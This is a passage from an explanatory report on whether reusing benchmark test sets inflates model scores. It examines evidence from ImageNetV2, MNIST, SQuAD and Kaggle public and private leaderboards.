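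Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, identified the matching step as a cause of the accuracy drop. Ten workers give only a rough estimate of an image's true selection frequency, the share of all such workers who would select it. The errors average out to zero for any given image, but not across images chosen by their measured frequencies.

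To see why, suppose there are two kinds of image, clear and doubtful. Workers tick a clear image with probability 0.9 and a doubtful one with probability 0.6. Suppose also that 80% of the original images are clear, because the ImageNet team had already filtered them, but only 30% of the unfiltered Flickr candidates are. Ten workers judge each image.

1. A clear image gets exactly eight ticks with probability 0.194, and a doubtful one with probability 0.121.
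2. Among 1,000 original images, about 155 clear and 24 doubtful ones get eight ticks, so 86% of the original images with eight ticks are clear.
3. Among 1,000 candidates, about 58 clear and 85 doubtful ones get eight ticks, so only 41% of those are clear.
4. Replacing each original image with a random candidate that has the same number of ticks, and doing this for every number from zero to ten, gives a new set in which 61% of the images are clear instead of 80%.

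Both sets have a measured average of 0.84, but the true average of the new one is 0.78. A model that gets 85% of clear images and 50% of doubtful ones right scores 78.0% on the original set and 71.3% on the new one, a drop of 6.7 points without any overfitting.

More workers would reduce the bias. Engstrom and colleagues work out a case in which the true frequencies follow smooth distributions, Beta(2, 2) for the candidates and Beta(3, 2) for the original images. Then, with $n$ workers, a share $n/(n+4)$ of the matched set looks like the original images, and the rest looks like unfiltered candidates. The share is 71% for 10 workers and 91% for 40.

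To check whether this had happened to ImageNetV2, Engstrom and colleagues showed each original and new image to 40 new workers. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones. The new images, which had scored two points higher than the originals in the first measurement, now scored 4.5 points lower. Both averages were higher than before, probably because Engstrom and colleagues paid workers more and admitted only those with good records.

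The bias also appears in the data Recht and colleagues collected. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with five workers per image instead of ten, the accuracy drop grew from 12 to 14 points. When they matched images using five workers' ticks and checked the result against the remaining workers' ticks, the selection frequency estimated from the first five was two to three points too high.

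"Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication" estimates how models would score on ImageNetV2 if its true selection frequencies matched those of ImageNet. The simplest of its three methods gives more weight to new images with high measured frequencies until the two distributions agree. Frequencies measured with 40 workers are still noisy, so this removes only part of the bias. The second method adds a standard correction, the jackknife, which estimates the remaining bias by leaving out one worker at a time. The third fits a statistical model to the true frequencies, treating each worker's decision to select an image as a random draw.

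| Correction | Average drop that remains (points) |
|---|---|
| None | 11.7 ± 1.0 |
| Reweighting by the 40 workers' ticks | 5.7 |
| Reweighting with the jackknife | 4.6 |
| Statistical model of the true frequencies | 3.6 ± 1.5 |

By the last estimate, the difference in selection frequency accounts for 8.1 of the 11.7 points. Engstrom and colleagues measured a slope of 1.13 ± 0.05 before the correction and 1.01 ± 0.09 after it.

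### Trained people did equally well on both sets

If the new images are harder, people might make more mistakes on them too. Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*. Five of the paper's authors first trained on other ImageNet images to tell the 1,000 classes apart, then each labelled 1,000 images from ImageNet and 1,000 from ImageNetV2, shuffled together. They had a guide to confusing classes and 100 example images per class, and spent a median of 26 seconds per image.

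Shankar and colleagues also changed the scoring, counting an answer as correct if it matched any valid label. A photo of a desk often shows both a laptop and a mouse, but ImageNet accepts only one of these labels. To identify the valid labels, three of the authors had reviewed every label that 72 models proposed for some 40,000 images, and the group later reviewed the human answers too. "Quick images" in the table are those that people labelled in a median time of at most a minute.

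| | All images, ImageNet | All images, ImageNetV2 | Quick images, ImageNet | Quick images, ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2% | 75.7% | 86.8% | 79.6% |
| FixRes, the best model | 95.5% | 89.6% | 96.2% | 92.3% |
| Person A | 91.9% | 91.1% | 97.6% | 97.5% |
| Person D | 95.7% | 94.8% | 99.3% | 98.3% |
| Person E | 97.3% | 96.5% | 99.5% | 98.6% |

Each of the five people scored within a percentage point of their original ImageNet accuracy on ImageNetV2, while the models scored five to eight points lower. Two of the people, D and E, had never seen the test images before, so memory can't explain their results. Even on the quick images, FixRes lost about four points.

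This may not be a sign of overfitting, even though the models lost accuracy on images that trained people found no harder. The three versions of ImageNetV2 show that selection frequency has a large effect on models' scores even when all the images are new. Crowd workers and models could both struggle with an unusual view of an object that a trained person with a guide still recognises. ImageNetV2 could also easily be slightly harder for people, since the samples are small and each person's score is uncertain by one to two points. Four of the five people did slightly worse on ImageNetV2, and fewer of its images were quick to label (714, against 756 from ImageNet).

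### Images with several correct labels

*The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues, 2024) attributes the accuracy drop on ImageNetV2 mainly to scoring that accepts only one label per image. Under that usual rule, the 315 models tested lost 6 to 14 points. When any valid label counted, they lost 0 to 11 points, and 78 of them lost less than one. These smaller losses suggest that part of the original drop came from the single-label rule.

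Their argument depends on many more images having several valid labels in ImageNetV2 (48%) than in ImageNet (16%). However, these figures come from different annotation projects, and accepting more labels also makes it easier for a model's prediction to count as correct. Anzaku and colleagues cite much closer figures from Shankar and colleagues, who annotated both sets using the same procedure. In samples of 1,000 images from each set, 34.4% of the ImageNetV2 images and 30.0% of the ImageNet images had several labels.

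How much of the drop can be explained by images with several objects depends on the figures used. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) reports that models score over ten points lower on such ImageNet images, and that this penalty nearly vanishes when the label of any object in the image counts as correct. With a ten-point penalty, a difference of 32 percentage points in the share of these images would explain about 3.2 points of the drop, while a difference of 4.4 would explain only about 0.4. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled the ImageNet validation set and found several valid labels for 33.3% of the images. That is twice the share Anzaku and colleagues used, so their near-zero accuracy losses probably result partly from more generous labels on the new set.

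### How much adaptive overfitting could remain

The bias that Engstrom and colleagues found is part of the distribution gap, so their result supports the view of Recht and colleagues that most of the drop is unrelated to reuse. But it also weakens one of Recht and colleagues' arguments, because the corrected slope could be as low as 0.92. At that slope, a 26-point lead on the old set would shrink to about 24 points on equally difficult new images, and late models' scores on the old set could be inflated by about two points more than early models' scores.

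Engstrom and colleagues do not attribute the remaining 3.6 points to overfitting. Some of it may be bias that they did not model. For instance, workers differ in how readily they tick any image, which adds noise. The original images also had to satisfy two groups of workers, those who built ImageNet and those who measured selection frequencies years later. The new images had to satisfy only the second group.

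The 3.6-point figure is also not a firm upper limit on the average inflation. Recht and colleagues removed wrongly labelled images from the new set by hand, whereas Volkov and colleagues find that about 12% of the original validation labels are wrong. If cleaner labels made the new set easier in ways that selection frequency doesn't capture, they could have hidden some of the inflation.

The best evidence against a large inflation of all models' validation scores comes from the original ImageNet data. Recht and colleagues repeated their CIFAR-10 cross-validation on ImageNet, testing a ResNet-50 on five held-out sets of 50,000 training images. Its top-5 accuracy was 92.5% to 92.7% on these sets, 92.5% on the validation set and 84.7% on ImageNetV2, so the validation score shows no sign of inflation. The comparison is imperfect because the training images came from several search engines and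 researchers also chose settings that fit those images well.

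## MNIST and SQuAD: new test data from the original sources

Recht and colleagues had to find new photographs and match them to the old ones, so they couldn't be sure that both sets were equally hard. Two other benchmarks allow a closer match. For MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, most of the original test data had gone unused since 1994. For SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark, researchers could write new questions about articles from the original list.

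### Recovering 50,000 lost digits

MNIST's creators took its digits from a larger collection called NIST, written by 2,000 Census Bureau employees and 500 high school students. They mixed digits from both groups to make a training set and a test set of 60,000 digits each, but released only 10,000 of the test digits, possibly because the computers of the time were slow. The other 50,000 were lost. Researchers have since published hundreds of results on the released 10,000. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), the best methods now reach about 99.87% accuracy, or about 13 mistakes.

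Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, set out to recreate the missing digits. The NIST originals still existed, but the only account of how the MNIST team had processed them was two paragraphs in a 1994 paper. Those paragraphs specify which digits to take, although following them gives one zero too many and one eight too few. They give much less detail on how to crop, shrink and centre the images.

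Yadav and Bottou started from an odd resampling routine that had survived in old code. Their first images looked right, but they couldn't reliably pair them with the real MNIST digits, because many digits have similar shapes and differ only in the grey pixels along their edges. They found a few certain matches, such as the lightest zero in each set, and adjusted the routine until the edges matched. An algorithm could then pair the images across the two full training sets, and the worst matches showed what was still wrong. The extra zero was a duplicate that the MNIST team had removed.

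In the final version, 147 of the 60,000 training images are shifted by one pixel. Apart from these shifts, no pixel differs from the original by more than 3 on a scale of 0 to 255. Yadav and Bottou tuned the procedure on training images only, so the 10,000 known test digits are an independent check. LeNet-5, a convolutional network from the 1990s, misclassified 0.82% of the original test digits and 0.81% of their reconstructions. Flaws in the reconstruction are therefore unlikely to explain a difference in error rate on the other 50,000 test digits.

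### Slightly more errors, nearly the same ranking

The table shows ten models that Yadav and Bottou trained on MNIST. The four TFKR models come from an online MNIST challenge.

| Model | Error, old 10,000 | Error, recovered 50,000 | Increase (points) | Rank, old → new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFKR-a | 0.24% | 0.32% | 0.08 | 1 → 1 |
| VGG-11 | 0.37% | 0.53% | 0.16 | 2 → 3 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.41% | 0.51% | 0.10 | 3 → 2 |
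| TFKR-c | 0.46% | 0.56% | 0.10 | 4 → 4 |
| TFKR-d | 0.58% | 0.69% | 0.11 | 5 → 5 |
| LeNet-5 | 0.82% | 1.08% | 0.26 | 6 → 7 |
| TFKR-b | 0.86% | 0.97% | 0.11 | 7 → 6 |
| Support vector machine | 1.47% | 1.80% | 0.33 | 8 → 8 |
| Network with one hidden layer | 1.61% | 2.02% | 0.41 | 9 → 9 |
| Nearest neighbours | 2.95% | 3.19% | 0.24 | 10 → 10 |

After 25 years of reuse, the old test set overstates these models' accuracy by 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points. That is small compared with the 2.7 points between the best and worst models, though TFKR-a's error rate is a third higher on the new digits than on the old ones. Because the new digits come from the same collection, this comparison can also detect inflation that is equal for every model, which the rebuilt image sets could not. It rules out a uniform inflation of several points.

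Reuse may not have caused these small gaps. If each digit is treated as an independent draw, six of the ten gaps are smaller than 1.5 standard errors. All ten gaps are in the same direction, but they were all measured against the same 10,000 old digits, and if those digits happened to be slightly easy, every error rate on them would be lower. Nearest neighbours, which labels a digit by finding the most similar training digits, has few settings to tune, yet its gap is about as large as LeNet-5's.

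The old test set isn't quite a random sample of the full 60,000 either. About half of it seems to be a random selection of students' digits, but the other 4,999 digits are a consecutive block from only 48 Census employees. Yadav and Bottou point out that the employees wrote so cleanly that their digits add few errors. But employees also wrote about half of the recovered digits, and misreading those just half a percentage point more often than the digits of the original 48 would account for LeNet-5's whole gap. Differences between writers are a real possibility, since *Spectral smooth tests for goodness-of-fit* (2023) finds statistically significant differences between MNIST's training and test images for eight of the ten digits.

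Choosing settings by their scores on the old digits also worked well. The best number of neighbours and the best support vector machine settings were the same on the old and recovered digits. For the network with one hidden layer, the best width was 700 units on the old digits and 1,100 on the recovered ones, but all widths from 300 to 1,100 did about equally well. One support vector machine with an extreme setting did unusually badly on the recovered digits. On their web page for the paper, Yadav and Bottou relay Bernhard Schölkopf's suggestion that this model may react to tiny differences in pixel values in the reconstruction.

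### Why a difference between two models is less noisy than either score

Yadav and Bottou say the ranking is stable because researchers compare models on the same digits. Suppose model A misreads 200 of 10,000 digits and model B misreads 170, in the following pattern.

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 9,790 | 10 |
| **A wrong** | 40 | 160 |

A's error rate is 2.0% (standard error 0.14 points) and B's is 1.7% (standard error 0.13 points). If the two scores came from separate test sets, their difference would have a standard error of $\sqrt{0.14^2+0.13^2} \approx 0.19$ points. The observed difference of 0.30 points would be only 1.6 standard errors, too little to tell which model is better.

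On a shared test set, the 160 digits that both models misread cancel out. If the sample had happened to contain 20 more illegible digits, both models would have made 20 more errors and the difference would be the same. Only the 50 digits on which exactly one model is wrong matter. Write $n_{12}$ for the number that only A misreads and $n_{21}$ for the number that only B misreads. When the models are equally good, each of these digits is as likely to favour one as the other, so the difference between the error rates has a standard error of

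$$\frac{\sqrt{n_{12}+n_{21}}}{n} = \frac{\sqrt{40+10}}{10{,}000} \approx 0.07 \text{ points}$$

The same 0.30-point difference is now 4.2 standard errors. Its standard error is about half that of either score, and measuring it as precisely with separate test sets would take about seven times as many digits in each set.

This advantage lasts through many comparisons. With a Bonferroni correction (a union bound over all the comparisons), we can still conclude with 95% confidence that B is better when making up to 4,545 comparisons between pairs of models. But after only 50 experiments, the corrected interval around A's own error rate is 2% ± 0.5%, which includes B's error rate.

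However, the union bound doesn't cover a search guided by earlier scores. Pairing also helps only if models make similar mistakes. For example, two of the coin-toss labelings in the majority-vote attack disagree on about 5,000 of 10,000 items, so the standard error of their difference in accuracy is 0.71 points, the same as with separate test sets. More generally, Fregonara and colleagues state that a ranking is safe when the true difference between two models is larger than the difference in how much the test set happens to favour each.

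A very small lead can still be due to chance. In both swaps in the MNIST table, one model had classified four more digits correctly than the other on the old test set. That lead is significant at the 95% level if the better model got every digit right that the other did, but a few mistakes that only the better model made are enough to make it inconclusive.

Language models add another source of noise, because they can answer the same question differently each time. Two models don't share this noise, so pairing can't remove it. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives typical figures for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For models that solve about half the problems, a difference must reach 11 points to be significant without pairing, or 8 with it. Pairing and also averaging several answers to each problem reduces this to between 2 and 4 points. Leaderboards also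 compare many models at once. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) scored six models on 1,497 shared questions and found that claims about their ranking need both pairing and a correction for the number of comparisons.

### New SQuAD questions about Wikipedia

Each SQuAD question comes with a short passage from Wikipedia, and the model must pick out the words in the passage that answer it. The usual measure, F1, gives partial credit for overlapping words. If the correct answer is "World Music Awards" and a model picks "World Music Awards in 2006", three of the five words it picked are correct (0.6), and it found all three words of the correct answer (1). F1 is the harmonic mean of these two shares, $2 \times 0.6 \times 1/(0.6+1) = 0.75$, or 75 points out of 100. Exact match, a stricter measure, would score this answer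 0.

Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, built a new SQuAD test set with 7,938 questions. They drew 48 unused articles from the SQuAD team's list of 10,000 and took the text as it stood around SQuAD's publication in June 2016. They ran the original processing code and matched the passage lengths. Mechanical Turk workers then wrote and answered questions with the same instructions and interface, for the same inflation-adjusted pay. The match is imperfect because the workers were recruited years later and each handled at most five paragraphs instead of a whole article.

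Miller and colleagues tested more than 100 models from the SQuAD leaderboard on the new questions. The models lost 1.5 points on average, and 95% scored within 2.7 points of their old result. The top model, XLNet, stayed first, and no model in the full table of 104 moved more than 12 places. A linear function of the old scores explained 99% of the variation in the new ones.

Miller and colleagues conclude from this that there is no evidence of adaptive overfitting. The results rule out a large effect, but the fitted line has a slope of 0.92, and growing inflation would produce a slope below 1. XLNet leads BiDAF, a much older model, by 17.9 points on the old test set and 15.8 on the new one. The difference of about two points could be inflation.

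People also scored lower on the new Wikipedia questions. Three of the paper's authors practised on 500 training questions and then answered about 1,000 questions from each set. They averaged 95.1 points on the original SQuAD questions and 92.4 on the new ones, the same loss as XLNet's. Nobody had selected these people by their SQuAD scores, so reuse can't explain their loss. Another explanation is that some of the new questions or reference answers may be worse. Such flaws would lower the slope if they were mostly in questions that weak models get wrong anyway. When Miller and colleagues removed malformed questions and answers by hand, the models gained 0.86 points on average, but the linear trend remained. Each person's score on the new set is uncertain by more than a point, so the best models' scores may still be somewhat inflated.

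The choice of articles adds uncertainty. Miller and colleagues report an average 95% interval of ±0.6 points for a model's new score, treating the questions as independent. But the 7,938 questions come from only 48 articles, and one difficult article can lower scores on many questions. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Evan Miller, 2024), allowing for this kind of grouping tripled the standard error on DROP, another reading benchmark, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. A similar correction for SQuAD could make the average drop of 1.5 points compatible with chance.

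SQuAD's original data provide a further check, because its creators published the answers to the development set, which serves as a validation set, but kept the test answers hidden. Researchers used the development set heavily to choose models, yet most models score about the same on both sets, and the line relating the two scores has a slope of 0.97. The three clear exceptions had been trained directly on the development set. The comparison therefore makes contamination easy to detect, but it shows little sign that model selection inflated scores.

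### Larger losses on news, Reddit and Amazon text

Miller and colleagues used the same procedure to write questions about New York Times articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. These three sets deliberately sample different populations. The table gives losses in F1 points from the original SQuAD scores.

| New text | Average model | BERT-Large | People | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
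| Wikipedia | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 0.92 |
| New York Times | 3.8 | 2.1 | 0.1 | 1.02 |
| Reddit | 14.0 | 11.5 | 2.9 | 1.19 |
| Amazon | 17.4 | 11.9 | 3.0 | 1.36 |

Every loss in a column is measured from the same score on the old test set, so any inflation in that score contributes equally to all four rows. Reuse of the old test set therefore can't explain any of the roughly 16 extra points that the average model loses on Amazon reviews compared with new Wikipedia text. The Amazon questions aren't much harder for people, who score 92.4 on the new Wikipedia questions and 92.1 on the Amazon ones, but BERT-Large drops from 90.8 to 80.8.

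Miller and colleagues could not explain why the new text is so difficult for models. On Reddit, differences in answer types would predict a drop of two to three points, and differences in sentence structure a drop of about two, but the actual drop was 14. Rankings are also less stable across sources. XLNet ranked first on both Wikipedia test sets but 34th on the New York Times questions.

Training on SQuAD seems to account for part of the loss on other datasets. *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) tested over 350 models on SQuAD and 15 other datasets, including these four. Models that answered from instructions or a few examples in the prompt, without further training, lost less on the other datasets than fully trained models with the same SQuAD score. The best fully trained model beat the best model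 prompted with examples by more than ten points on SQuAD, but the two did about equally well on the other datasets. Most of that lead came from fitting the kind of questions and text in SQuAD's training set. The lead would remain on a new test set drawn from the same population, so a test for adaptive overfitting would not reveal it.

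## Kaggle: public and private scores in 120 competitions

The recovered MNIST digits and the new SQuAD questions came from the original sources, but partly from different writers. Most contests on the competition platform Kaggle avoid this difference because the organisers split a single test set at random into a public part and a private part. Entrants receive all the test items without labels and don't know which part each belongs to. Whenever they submit predictions, Kaggle's server scores both parts but shows only the public score. After the deadline it reveals the private scores, which decide the result.

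The public part is therefore a reused test set, and the private part is a held-out set. Because the split is random, there is no distribution gap, and the two scores differ only by the adaptivity gap and the sampling error of the private part. Inflation would be visible in the difference between them even if every entry shared it.

Roelofs and colleagues compared public and private scores in 120 classification contests, using Kaggle's published records. Each contest had at least 1,000 submissions before its deadline. They looked most closely at the 34 contests scored by plain accuracy, and used the four with the most submissions as examples.

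| Contest | Submissions | Public items | Private items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can we predict voting outcomes? | 35,247 | 249,344 (or 696) | 249,343 (or 696) |
| Allstate Purchase Prediction | 24,532 | 59,657 | 139,199 |
| TensorFlow Speech Recognition | 24,263 | 3,171 | 155,365 |
| Cdiscount Image Classification | 5,859 | 530,455 | 1,237,727 |

The paper gives two sizes for the voting contest, the larger in its main text and the smaller in its appendix. The difference affects how much we can conclude from that contest.

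### All submissions, then the top tenth

In their first analysis, Roelofs and colleagues plotted the private accuracy of every submission against its public accuracy. In all four contests, the fitted line ran close to the diagonal, where the two scores are equal, with no sign of the plateau that widespread overfitting would produce. Submissions scattered very little around the line in three contests, and in the fourth the scatter was mostly symmetric. The line was also close to the diagonal in all but one of the 34 accuracy contests.

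Such a plot includes many early or careless attempts, which could hide overfitting among the leaders. The second analysis therefore kept only the top 10% of submissions by public accuracy. The voting and Cdiscount entries stayed on the diagonal. The top entries did about a point better on the private part than on the public one in the speech contest, and about a point worse in the Allstate contest.

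Sampling error is unlikely to explain the Allstate gap. The top entries were right about 55% of the time, and at that accuracy the difference between public and private scores has a standard error of 0.24 points. Picking entries by public score explains part of the gap. If all entries were equally good and their chance errors independent, the top tenth would have public scores about 1.75 standard errors too high on average, or 0.36 points here. The rest may come from entrants who used earlier public scores to guide later entries. Even so, the inflation is small for a contest with over 24,000 submissions.

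Blum and Hardt had earlier examined a Kaggle contest on photo quality with 3,600 public and 8,400 private items. The top 50 entries did slightly worse on the public part, the opposite of what overfitting would cause. However, they picked these 50 by their private scores, which tends to make the private part look better. Blum and Hardt suspected that the public part contained more hard photos.

### Comparing the gaps with chance

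In their third analysis, Roelofs and colleagues calculate how often a random split alone would produce a gap as large as the one observed. They hold a submission's total number of mistakes fixed and imagine randomly dividing the test set many times. The p-value is the share of these divisions in which the public and private accuracies differ by at least the observed amount.

For example, suppose a submission makes 800 mistakes on 4,000 items, of which 1,000 are public. A random split puts 200 of the mistakes in the public part on average, with a standard deviation of about 11. If the actual split has 185 public mistakes and 615 private ones, the accuracies are 81.5% and 79.5%. A gap of two points or more arises in about 18% of random splits (a p-value of 0.18), so chance could easily produce this one. With ten times as many items and the same accuracies, the p-value would be about 1 in 60,000.

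If nobody had overfitted and each submission had its own random split, the p-values would be spread evenly between 0 and 1, with 5% below 0.05. Roelofs and colleagues found roughly this pattern in the voting contest, and among teams' first submissions in the speech and Cdiscount contests. Most of the other groups had many more small p-values than chance predicts. In all four contests, the top 10% had the smallest p-values, followed by all submissions and then first submissions.

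Adaptive overfitting would produce this order, since first submissions are the least adapted to the public part. One of the paper's peer reviewers took the p-values as strong evidence of mild overfitting. But small p-values have other explanations. All submissions to a contest share one split, and many entrants use the same software libraries. If the public part happens to suit a popular type of model, thousands of similar entries will all have small p-values for the same reason. In a very large test set, even a tiny departure from a random split is statistically significant. The test also counts gaps in both directions, so the small p-values of the top speech entries, which did better on the private part, are not a sign of inflated public scores.

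Evenly spread p-values are better evidence, provided the test could have detected inflation. In the voting contest, whether it could depends on which of the two sizes is correct. If the public and private parts have 696 items each, the gap between a model's two scores has a standard error of 2.6 points at 65% accuracy, and the p-values would look much the same if every public score were inflated by a point. If each part has about 249,000 items, the standard error is 0.14 points and a one-point inflation would be obvious.

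### Five outliers and the 10,000-item minimum

Roelofs and colleagues also averaged the gap between public and private accuracy over all submissions to each contest. Most of these averages lay between −2 and +2 points, spread evenly around zero. In five contests, public scores were on average more than 2 points higher than private scores.

| Contest | Public items | Private items | Likely cause |
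|---|---|---|---|
| TAU Robot Surface Detection | 852 | 853 | organisers assigned separate stretches of sensor recordings to each part |
| DecMeg2014, decoding brain recordings | 1,745 | 2,313 | only seven human subjects, split by person |
| PadhAI Text and Non-Text | 90 | 210 | small test set |
| KaKR ML month | 209 | 209 | small test set |
| Review Sentiment (Light) | 400 | 100 | small test set |

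In the last three contests, chance alone could produce a large average gap. A score of 80% on 100 private items has a standard error of 4 points. Averaging over the contest's 3,528 submissions hardly reduces this error, because every submission is scored on the same 100 items. Roelofs and colleagues add that the gap shrinks among the very best submissions to the small contests, whereas overfitting should make it grow.

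The researchers set all five contests aside as unsuitable for measuring adaptive overfitting. That is reasonable for a study of random splits, but it narrows the conclusion, because theory predicts the most overfitting on small test sets. Another reviewer objected that the seven-subject contest resembles real use, because a decoder of brain recordings has to work on people it was not trained on. A random split would have put recordings from the same people in both parts and made the private scores too optimistic. In the reviewer's experience, adaptive overfitting is particularly troublesome when the split is almost, but not quite, random.

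Based on the accuracy contests, Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test items, public and private combined, as a reasonable minimum to protect against adaptive overfitting. They note that a reliable recommendation needs a broader study. Their appendix lists 13 accuracy contests with fewer than 10,000 items, including all five outliers. The other eight had no unusual gap, though one of them had only 50 public and 50 private items. The largest outlier had 4,058 items, and none of the four contests with between 5,000 and 10,000 items was an outlier. The data therefore support avoiding very small test sets, but not 10,000 as a specific threshold.

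The total number of test items can also be misleading, because entrants overfit only to the public part. A contest based on CIFAR-10 had 10,000 test items, but only 300 were public. Most of the contests with large gaps between public and private scores were "in-class" contests, which teachers typically set up for their students. Roelofs and colleagues suspect that these get less quality control than contests with prize money.

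The other 86 contests used measures such as AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive item above a random negative one. Kaggle's records contain only total scores for these contests, not results for each item, so Roelofs and colleagues could not calculate p-values or error bars. The plots looked similar to those for accuracy. The appendix discusses 14 exceptions, nearly all with an obvious design fault. In some, the organisers had split the data by date or by person, or entrants knew which items were private. In others, the organisers released a second test set later, in one case to replace a first set that a team had found on a public website, labels included.

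### Why a fall in rank is weak evidence

Kaggle users often judge overfitting by the "shake-up", the changes in rank when the private scores appear. Roelofs and colleagues chose not to study it, because chance can greatly change the ranks of similar models in a crowded contest. If 1,000 teams are spread evenly over two percentage points of accuracy, a team whose score changes by 0.1 points relative to its rivals' moves 50 places. Code sharing makes such crowding more likely. *A Data-Centric Perspective on Evaluating Machine Learning Models for Tabular Data* (2024) likewise warns that where entrants share solutions widely, a large gain in rank may reflect only a minor gain in score.

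Ranks on a small private set can be unstable, as they were on MS MARCO, a search-engine leaderboard that is not part of Kaggle. *MS MARCO* (2021) compares entries on 5,793 public queries and 45 private ones, resampling the queries 1,000 times to see how stable the ranks were. When the private queries had the same kind of relevance labels as the public ones, the leading public entry ranked third or fourth on average in the private set, depending on the measure. But its rank varied much more there, as expected with so few queries, so the drop is poor evidence of overfitting.

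A contest on detecting the Higgs boson provides a clearer case of overfitting. According to *Towards impactful challenges* (2023), one entrant tried to raise his public score with a script that submitted slightly altered versions of his entry five times a day, the maximum allowed. He finished first on the public leaderboard and seventh on the private one. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) puts him eighth, and reports a sharp peak in his team's public score curve that is missing from the private one. This peak and his account of the script are together much better evidence of overfitting than the change in rank. Even with this deliberate search, he fell only six or seven places among close to 2,000 participants.

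*AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, 2025) credits Roelofs and colleagues with showing that the public leaderboard predicts the order of entries on the private one. That goes beyond what Roelofs and colleagues tested, since public and private scores can agree to within a point even when many of the leading entries change places.

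### Entrants know that the private score decides

Researchers who publish on a benchmark report their results on the reused test set itself, so inflation makes their method look better. Kaggle entrants gain nothing lasting from an inflated public score, so they have good reason to check their models on their own data and to distrust small public gains. *Machine Learning Applications in Head and Neck Radiation Oncology* describes two contests in which each team chose two of its submissions for the final ranking, so the teams also had to judge which entries would do well on unseen data.

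These incentives could make overfitting milder on Kaggle than on an ordinary benchmark with equally heavy use. But the study covers all submissions made before the deadline, not just teams' final choices. The public leaderboard was visible throughout, and many entrants clearly tried to climb it. The low inflation therefore can't be entirely due to careful final choices, though it may partly reflect caution about what to submit.

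Trusting the public score can also lead an entrant to discard a better model. *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports an entrant's own scores from a language-model contest. The entrant's submission with the highest private score, 0.860, had a public score of only 0.844. A reference model had a higher public score, 0.856, but a private score of 0.832. Choosing by public score would have meant keeping the weaker model and giving up a result good enough for a medal. *MLE-bench* (2024), which tests AI agents on Kaggle tasks, ranks them by private score because its developers found that submissions sometimes overfit the public score.

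A private test set also loses its value as held-out data if organisers keep reporting scores on it. The ARC Prize, a contest built on abstract reasoning puzzles, repeatedly used the same 100 private tasks. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) recounts that by 2024 the organisers had reported about 10,000 scores on these tasks and acknowledged a risk of overfitting.

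### Regression contests

All 120 contests were about classification. In regression, where models predict a quantity such as a price or a length, a few items with very large errors can dominate the score. The test set then behaves like a smaller one, with more chance variation for entrants to exploit. Roelofs and colleagues left the question of overfitting in regression open because answering it would probably require each entry's individual predictions. In *Are We Learning Yet?* (2021), Liao, Taori and colleagues reviewed 107 papers on evaluation failures and found little or no overfitting from reuse on popular benchmarks. They caution that the evidence is mostly about classification and that regression may be more affected. Their conclusion rests largely on the studies of MNIST, CIFAR-10, ImageNet, SQuAD and Kaggle described here, so it doesn't independently confirm them.

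*Frame geometry, fascicle extrapolation and leaderboard overfitting in muscle ultrasound* (Kooklan, 2026) describes a regression contest in which entrants measured the thickness of a muscle and the length and angle of its fibre bundles in 309 ultrasound images, 103 public and 206 private. The score combined the average errors of the three measurements, so lower was better. Kooklan, who placed 69th of 690 teams, compared 65 pairs of submissions that differed in a single change and checked whether each change moved the public and private scores in the same direction.

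| Kind of change | Comparisons | Same direction in private |
|---|---|---|
| To his own measurement method | 24 | 17 |
| To the blend with other entrants' predictions | 21 | 19 |
| Late corrections | 20 | 9 |

The late corrections did no better than chance on the private score. They were small adjustments, such as lengthening all fibre estimates by a few percent, and Kooklan had chosen most of them for public gains of 0.002 to 0.004. The corrections in his final entry improved its public score from 0.248 to 0.239 but left the private score at 0.276. Larger changes were more reliable. Of the 29 that moved the public score by at least 0.01, 23 moved the private score in the same direction.

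Some large effects also reversed between public and private scores. Kooklan kept an old image model because newer ones raised his public error by about 0.01, but the newer models would have lowered his private error. This is one person's record from one contest, and it can't show that regression is worse than classification, because chance could greatly affect scores on either with only 103 public images.

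### Private data from a later period

Bönisch and Losaria (2025), in *Kaggle Chronicles*, examined Kaggle records up to June 2025 and found an average discrepancy of 5–10% between public and private scores. This figure isn't comparable with the gaps in the accuracy contests, which look smaller, because it combines contests with different scoring measures and includes some where the split was not random. In a brain tumour contest, for instance, the public and private scores were on different scales.

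Two of their examples are forecasting contests in which the private data came from a later period. In the Optiver contest, entrants predicted the closing prices of hundreds of stocks. Their public errors fell almost to zero, while their errors on real data from after the deadline improved only gradually. In the M5 contest, entrants forecast 28 days of sales at Walmart. Many top teams multiplied their forecasts by 1.02 to 1.05, because recent sales had been rising and June sales had risen in earlier years. Sales did not rise as expected in June 2016, and these teams ranked poorly.

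The M5 teams did adapt their forecasts to the public period, but their private scores suffered mostly because the data changed between periods. If the organisers had randomly divided the items of a single month, the same multiplier would probably have helped on both parts. The gap between the public and private scores was therefore mainly a distribution gap, as defined in this report. Roelofs and colleagues also suggested, based on their outliers, that changes in the data may be a more pressing problem than reuse.

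### Small leads and leaked answers

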